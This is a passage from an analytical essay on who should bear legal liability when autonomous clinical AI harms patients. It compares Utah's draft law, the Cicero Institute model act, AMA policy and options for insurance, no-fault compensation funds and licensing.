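| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The German averages were also higher when the AI agreed, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The German physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and the researchers had fewer of them than they wanted. Still, the results give little support to the fear that following unusual AI advice exposes doctors to more blame than rejecting it.

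### Blame and the nearest human

These findings support the worry that the nearest person will be blamed for a system they could not control. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls how the technology is used. According to Bettelheim, the researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

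How much of this blame a clinician deserves depends on what the clinician could have done. It is reasonable to blame a radiologist who had ten minutes and overlooked an obvious tumour, whatever the software reported. One whose hospital allowed 12 seconds per X-ray had far less control, but still bears some responsibility for signing, since the signature told other doctors that someone had read the image. Yet a verdict against that radiologist alone would leave the hospital free to keep the same workload and give the vendor little reason to fix the software.

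Fear of blame can also distort review. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". They may order another scan whenever the AI raises a flag, so false alarms would lead to extra scans for patients without the disease. When the AI wrongly clears an X-ray, the radiologist is also safer from blame for agreeing with it, which could reinforce automation bias in the cases where a second opinion is most valuable.

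One response is to protect clinicians from liability, as the AMA wants for physicians who use AI products as intended. The objection is that clinicians who face no liability may review the AI's output less carefully. Verdicchio and Perin give this objection a philosophical basis by arguing that holding someone responsible serves a largely preventive purpose, because rules and sanctions can motivate people to act differently.

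This is a good argument against complete immunity, but not for holding the clinician liable for everything. The threat of a lawsuit can get a radiologist to open an image, but it can't give them more time or reveal a flaw in the training data. The threat may also be weaker than doctors fear, since NSO notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether reducing liability makes clinicians review AI output less carefully.

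It is easier to justify holding radiologists liable for not looking at a scan than for failing to catch every error. A radiologist can open the image, form an opinion, and refuse to sign when there is no time to do so, but the vendor controls the software's errors and the hospital controls the workload. Participants in the *Nature Health* experiment seem to have drawn a similar distinction. They were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan twice than one who did not, although both reached the same wrong answer.

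## Proposals to make vendors answer for autonomous systems

If a radiologist should answer only for what a radiologist can control, someone else has to answer for the rest. Several recent proposals would shift responsibility towards vendors as their systems become more autonomous. The argument behind them goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever controls a source of harm should be responsible for it.
2. As a system becomes more autonomous, control over its output passes from the clinician to the vendor.
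3. So the vendor's responsibility should rise with the system's autonomy.

The AMA and Utah's AI office both accept something like the first premise. The AMA's brief of 29 October 2026 bases accountability on each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes the aim as putting responsibility "where the real decision was made". Blaming people for things they couldn't have changed seems unfair and does little to prevent harm.

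### Hospitals, vetoes and deterrence

The second premise is too simple because deployers also configure and monitor the software. A hospital that sets a sepsis threshold far too high could cause harm even if the vendor has done nothing wrong.

This objection changes the argument but does not refute it. Control passes from the clinician to organisations, and each should answer for its own decisions. The AMA's brief divides responsibility this way, with developers answering for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

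Responsibility for monitoring is harder to assign. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because flaws in a "black box" can be hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both sides probably need some duty to monitor, because a hospital can find out what happened to its patients, while a vendor is better placed to notice a fault that recurs across hospitals.

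A clinician may also keep the power to veto a prescription without having practical control over it. For example, a doctor who is in surgery when the software sends a blood pressure order has the authority to stop it but no practical way to do so. If the doctor had read the order and let it go ahead, much of the responsibility would rightly stay with the doctor.

Liability could also keep good software off the market, which is a reason to doubt that whoever controls a system should always be responsible for it. Suppose ordinary care leads to 30 serious injuries among 100,000 patients, mostly because people run out of medicine, and an autonomous renewal service would cut this to ten. The vendor could face lawsuits over all ten injuries, but hardly anyone sues over a prescription that nobody renewed. If the lawsuits cost more than the service earns, the vendor will withdraw it and 20 more people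 will be injured.

One reply is that the vendor can include the cost in its price. If three of the ten injured patients win an average of $500,000, the cost is $15 per patient, which may be affordable. Reducing the vendor's liability would leave the injured patients to bear that cost themselves. If the service is worth having but can't cover its costs, a state could subsidise it openly. This reply is less convincing for a start-up that can't predict its losses, and heavy liability could also tempt vendors to add a nominal reviewer who takes the blame.

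### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the state's 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". According to Nonalgorithmic, it divides clinical AI into three classes:

- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
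- Directive systems carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses "the specific output for the specific individual" in advance and has the power to alter or refuse it. Five arrangements don't count:

1. checking only a sample of outputs
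2. checking an output after it has reached the patient
3. confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
4. letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
5. giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

The fifth exclusion is the most ambitious because it depends on working conditions, which a hospital can change quickly. It should cover the radiologist who has 12 seconds for each X-ray, but the definitions seem to overlap in that case. A rushed click is arguably an "affirmative decision", which would make the system assistive, yet it isn't meaningful review, which would make the same system integrated autonomous. The class matters because it determines how a patient can sue. Unless the final law sets a number, courts will also have to decide how many outputs are too many for a clinician to review meaningfully.

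Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement like Doctronic's, and that agreement could not waive malpractice liability. These agreements are temporary, so it is unclear how a successful system would move beyond the pilot stage. The retinal camera has been legal to sell across the United States since 2018, but it diagnoses without review, so it might also need an agreement unless the law exempts FDA-authorised devices.

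For these two classes, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. That would remove the obstacle in *Sampson*, where the developer avoided liability partly because it was not a provider. Control extends to the developer and anyone else who has the right or the practical means to deploy the system, change its settings, restrict it or switch it off. Any one of them could owe the patient's full damages, although Utah law generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

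This helps patients, who wouldn't have to prove whether the vendor's model or the hospital's settings caused an error. But a well-insured hospital might have to pay for the mistake of a vendor with no money. The definition could also discourage hospitals from keeping the power to switch a system off, since that power would help make them liable. Hospitals that gave it up could still be liable, because deploying the system also counts as control.

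If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not cover hospitals or developers. It is also much narrower than immunity, since a radiologist who ignored an obvious tumour on the screen would not be protected.

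Hospitals would have to record the version and class of every AI tool, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. They would also have to record whom to tell when the tool fails and who answers legal claims. Before using a predictive tool, they would have to obtain information about how it was built and how it performs, which would partly replace the federal disclosures that HTI-5 abolishes. They could not make using a tool a condition of anyone's employment or payment.

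### The Cicero Institute's model act

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from the Cicero Institute, would give AI companies a permanent place in the health system by licensing them as "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Providers". The institute is a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Fully autonomous services would always need a licence, while software that only advises on a chronic condition would not. Companies with the higher grades of licence could prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances.

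ALEC, a group that develops model laws with state legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act*, but only as a draft submitted by a member. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

Under the act, a licensed company has a provider–patient relationship with anyone who reasonably relies on its service for health care decisions. It can therefore be liable if its care falls below that of a reasonable human provider in the same or a similar specialty. The company must have malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. It must also have "tail" cover, which pays claims that arrive after a policy ends. This cover must last for the state's time limit on malpractice claims plus one year, which is sensible because a start-up could fail before a patient discovers an injury.

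Every company normally begins with a provisional licence lasting at least two years. During that time, the act caps non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and disability, at an amount each state would choose. The cap protects only companies that have substantially complied with the act, and it doesn't apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct. The institute wants the cap to encourage companies to enter the market. But the cap applies when there is least evidence about the software, so the patients who take the greatest risk could receive less compensation than later patients.

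Fully autonomous services must tell patients about the cap and get their acknowledgement. But some patients may feel they have little choice about accepting it. Under the act, patients who can't see a suitable clinician in time can use a service despite the state's limits on its location or patient numbers, if a physician confirms their need.

Each company must name a physician as medical director to oversee its safety protocols. Under the act, this role creates no "per-se professional liability" for the AI's outputs. That fits the control argument if the director had nothing to do with the error. The director's liability is less clear if he or she had approved a protocol that ignored kidney tests, although "per-se" seems to leave room for a claim based on the director's own mistake.

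The act's rules on evidence have two weaknesses. Companies must keep a snapshot of each software version for two years so that regulators can replay a case, but they don't have to include components they can't access, such as another company's language model. In a chatbot, that model could be the part that went wrong. A patient might also sue after two years, when the insurance is still in force but the snapshot is gone.

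In a summary for legislators, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* argues that patients would have recourse if AI made a mistake, "a protection that does not exist for unregulated consumer apps". The quoted claim is overstated because patients can already sue an app's maker, though they may find it hard to win and the maker may be uninsured.

Nonalgorithmic is more concerned about the limits on regulators. A rule that materially restricts AI providers would need the support of two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor, and other licensing boards couldn't restrict reliance on these services. If the state missed its decision deadline, usually 90 days, a company that swore it met the requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence. The act therefore relies heavily on lawsuits to discipline companies, but limits what those lawsuits can cost for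 the first two years.

Federal law could also be an obstacle to AI prescribing, because it requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the software. One class of Cicero licence is meant for services that don't rely on FDA authorisation, so those services might have a state licence to prescribe and still not qualify under H.R. 238. The bill has no provision on who should pay for a wrong prescription, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

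### Professional bodies and the Senate

The AMA adopted a version of the control argument in 2019, when its policy stated that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. In November 2026, it went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a specific product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors. Utah's draft would instead stop hospitals from imposing such requirements.

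One of the AMA's examples is a system that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation, which the physician may be unable to verify. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in shifting liability away from them, but this is a fair example of responsibility without control. However, the phrase "as intended" could cause disputes. If the instructions tell physicians to check every output, a physician who was too busy to do so might lose the protection.

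The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 recommendations hold physicians responsible for their use of AI and accountable for resulting harm. This makes sense for assistive systems and reflects the fact that medical boards discipline doctors, not software companies. They offer little guidance when no physician was involved in the case. A presentation by the State of Utah to its medical board acknowledges that no regulatory categories exist for systems that behave like semi-autonomous practitioners.

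Bill Cassidy, who chairs the US Senate health committee, released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October. Nonalgorithmic notes that the draft would have Medicare run a trial of payments for AI that carries out clinical tasks independently. Such payments could give the government leverage over vendors, although payment is separate from liability. For example, Medicare could refuse to pay companies that had no insurance.

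### A vendor that already accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal camera, accepts liability without any law requiring it. Abramoff, Tobey and Char give the reasoning in the paper from which the company takes its definition of autonomy. They argue that a primary care doctor who can't diagnose retinal disease shouldn't have to answer for a diagnosis the software made. If a clinic uses the product properly and for its authorised purpose, they therefore think the creator should be liable for harm from the software's result and carry malpractice insurance for it.

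Those conditions leave the clinic with a lot of responsibility. If the camera detects disease and the clinic never tells the patient, the clinic is responsible for the resulting blindness. It is probably also responsible for harm that results from using the camera on a child outside the authorised age range, or from relying on it to rule out glaucoma.

The promise may also cost the company less than it seems. The camera misses some disease even when it works as designed, so a patient whose disease it missed would still have to show that something was wrong with the product or the company's conduct. Accepting liability makes clear whom to sue but doesn't guarantee payment. A company with less evidence or a more dangerous product might also refuse to accept liability, so voluntary promises could be least common for the products where patients most need them.

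| Proposal or arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who answers for an autonomous system | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft law | Open for comment | Anyone who controls it, as a health care provider | Temporary agreement with the state |
| Cicero act | Model law | The licensed company, with capped damages at first | State licence, insurance and bond |
| H.R. 238 | Not passed | Not addressed | State and FDA authorisation |
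| AMA policy | Calls for legislation | Developers and health systems, according to their roles | Insurance and disclosure |
| Boards' federation | Recommendations | The physician who uses the AI | Physician oversight |
| Cassidy draft | Discussion draft | Not settled by the payment test | To be tested through Medicare |
| Digital Diagnostics | In use | The vendor, for the software's result | Proper use within the authorised purpose |

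### One wrong renewal under two laws

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that a patient's lab values might require a provider to adjust a medicine even at a routine renewal. Suppose Doctronic's chatbot renews a blood thinner for 90 days for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. The patient's last kidney test is badly out of date, and the chatbot doesn't ask for a new one. The patient bleeds and survives, with $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $700,000 in non-economic losses. Assume that a careful doctor would have ordered a test first, and that the test would have prevented the bleed.

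Under Utah's draft, the result depends on the phase of the pilot. In phase one, a physician approves the renewal in advance, so the system is assistive if the review is meaningful. If the screen showed the date of the last test, the physician should have noticed it, and the physician or Doctronic as employer would probably have to pay. If the screen omitted the date, the presumption would probably protect the physician. The patient would then have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim against Doctronic and face all the obstacles that such claims face now.

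A vendor could therefore make the physicians who use its system safer from lawsuits by showing them less information, and its own liability might not increase much. One solution would be to treat the vendor as a provider whenever the presumption protects the clinician because the system hid or omitted the relevant information.

In the later phases, physicians review renewals afterwards, and eventually they review only a sample. Neither counts as meaningful review, so Doctronic would answer for the renewal as a health care provider. Utah already caps non-economic damages in malpractice cases at $450,000. If that cap also covered companies that control AI, Doctronic would owe $750,000 instead of $1 million.

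Under the Cicero act, Doctronic would also pay, because it would hold the licence. If the state set the provisional cap at $250,000, the patient would receive $550,000 during the first two years. With a full licence, the company would owe the whole $1 million, unless another state cap applied.

| Situation | Who pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft, physician saw the old test date | Physician or Doctronic | $750,000 |
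| Utah's draft, screen omitted the test date | Doctronic, if an ordinary claim succeeds | Uncertain |
| Utah's draft, no meaningful review | Doctronic | $750,000, or $1 million if the malpractice cap doesn't apply |
| Cicero act, provisional licence | Doctronic | $550,000 |
| Cicero act, full licence | Doctronic | $1 million, before any other cap |

The two laws would differ more if Doctronic had bought its software from another company. Under Utah's draft, the patient could recover full damages from either Doctronic or the developer. The Cicero act places the provider's duties on the licensed company, so a large developer could supply its software to a small operator and leave the patient with only an ordinary claim against the developer.

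If the care had been reasonable, the patient would probably receive nothing under either law. For example, the patient might have had a normal kidney test a week before the renewal and then bled anyway. A careful doctor would have made the same decision in that case.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A right to $550,000 in compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay it. Mandatory insurance deals with this, but the coverage has to be large enough for software, because one fault can injure many patients. The Cicero act, for example, mentions coverage of $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total, which is common for a single American doctor. If a faulty update injured 20 patients and each was owed $550,000, the total would be $11 million, and the policy would pay at most $3 million, or about 27 cents per dollar owed.

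The act directs companies to consider the number of patient encounters, and regulators should insist on this. Cover of $3 million is $1,500 per patient for a doctor with 2,000 patients, but only $15 per patient for a chatbot with 200,000.

Insurers could also push vendors to make their software safer. They might charge more to cover software that prescribes blood thinners than software that prescribes vitamins, or refuse to cover a company that keeps poor records of its software's decisions. But insurers have almost no past claims from autonomous prescribing on which to base a price, and one fault can injure many patients at once. They may therefore charge too much for safe systems or decline to cover new ones.

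Insurance normally pays only when the company is liable, so it wouldn't help a patient harmed despite reasonable care, but a no-fault compensation fund could. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. People claim against the government and don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Congress created the programme after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market, and people now worry that lawsuits could do much the same to AI vendors.

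Suppose an AI fund covered a million renewals a year and paid 40 injured patients an average of $250,000 each. A charge of $10 per renewal would cover the payments. But a flat charge would cost a careful vendor as much as a careless one, so it would do little to prevent injuries. The fund could charge more to vendors whose patients are injured more often. Patients could also keep the right to sue for gross negligence.

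Deciding whom to pay would also be difficult. Patients taking blood thinners sometimes bleed even when their care is correct, and a fund that paid for every bleed would become general health insurance. The fund would need a rule, such as paying only when an independent physician with access to the full record would have advised against the renewal. The closest thing to such a fund in the Cicero act is the $50,000 bond, payable to a state consumer protection fund, but that amount would cover only a sixth of this patient's bills and lost wages.

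### Licensing software like a doctor

A licence can prevent some injuries by keeping unsafe software away from patients, whereas lawsuits and compensation come after an injury. Utah is considering a licensing model based on medical training. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then enforce the rules for as long as the system was in use.

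A licence could cover either the software's task or the company. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October governance framework uses "licensure" to mean permission for an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", and states that this is not a licence to practise medicine. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "not AI". The Cicero act instead licenses the company as a provider. Nonalgorithmic objects that this binds a company while software makes the decision, whereas a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine and ask to explain a decision.

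For an injured patient, this matters less than whether someone with insurance is liable. Licensing each task has a clear advantage for prevention, because permission to renew blood pressure pills wouldn't extend to blood thinners, and a regulator could suspend one task without closing the whole service. A state could also require a company licence, which can cover things that a test of the software can't, such as whether the company pays its physicians for each renewal they approve.

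Either kind of licence would also need rules on which software updates send a system back to an earlier stage of training, and staff to apply those rules. Utah's AI office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and the state would have to monitor each accepted pilot as another residency.
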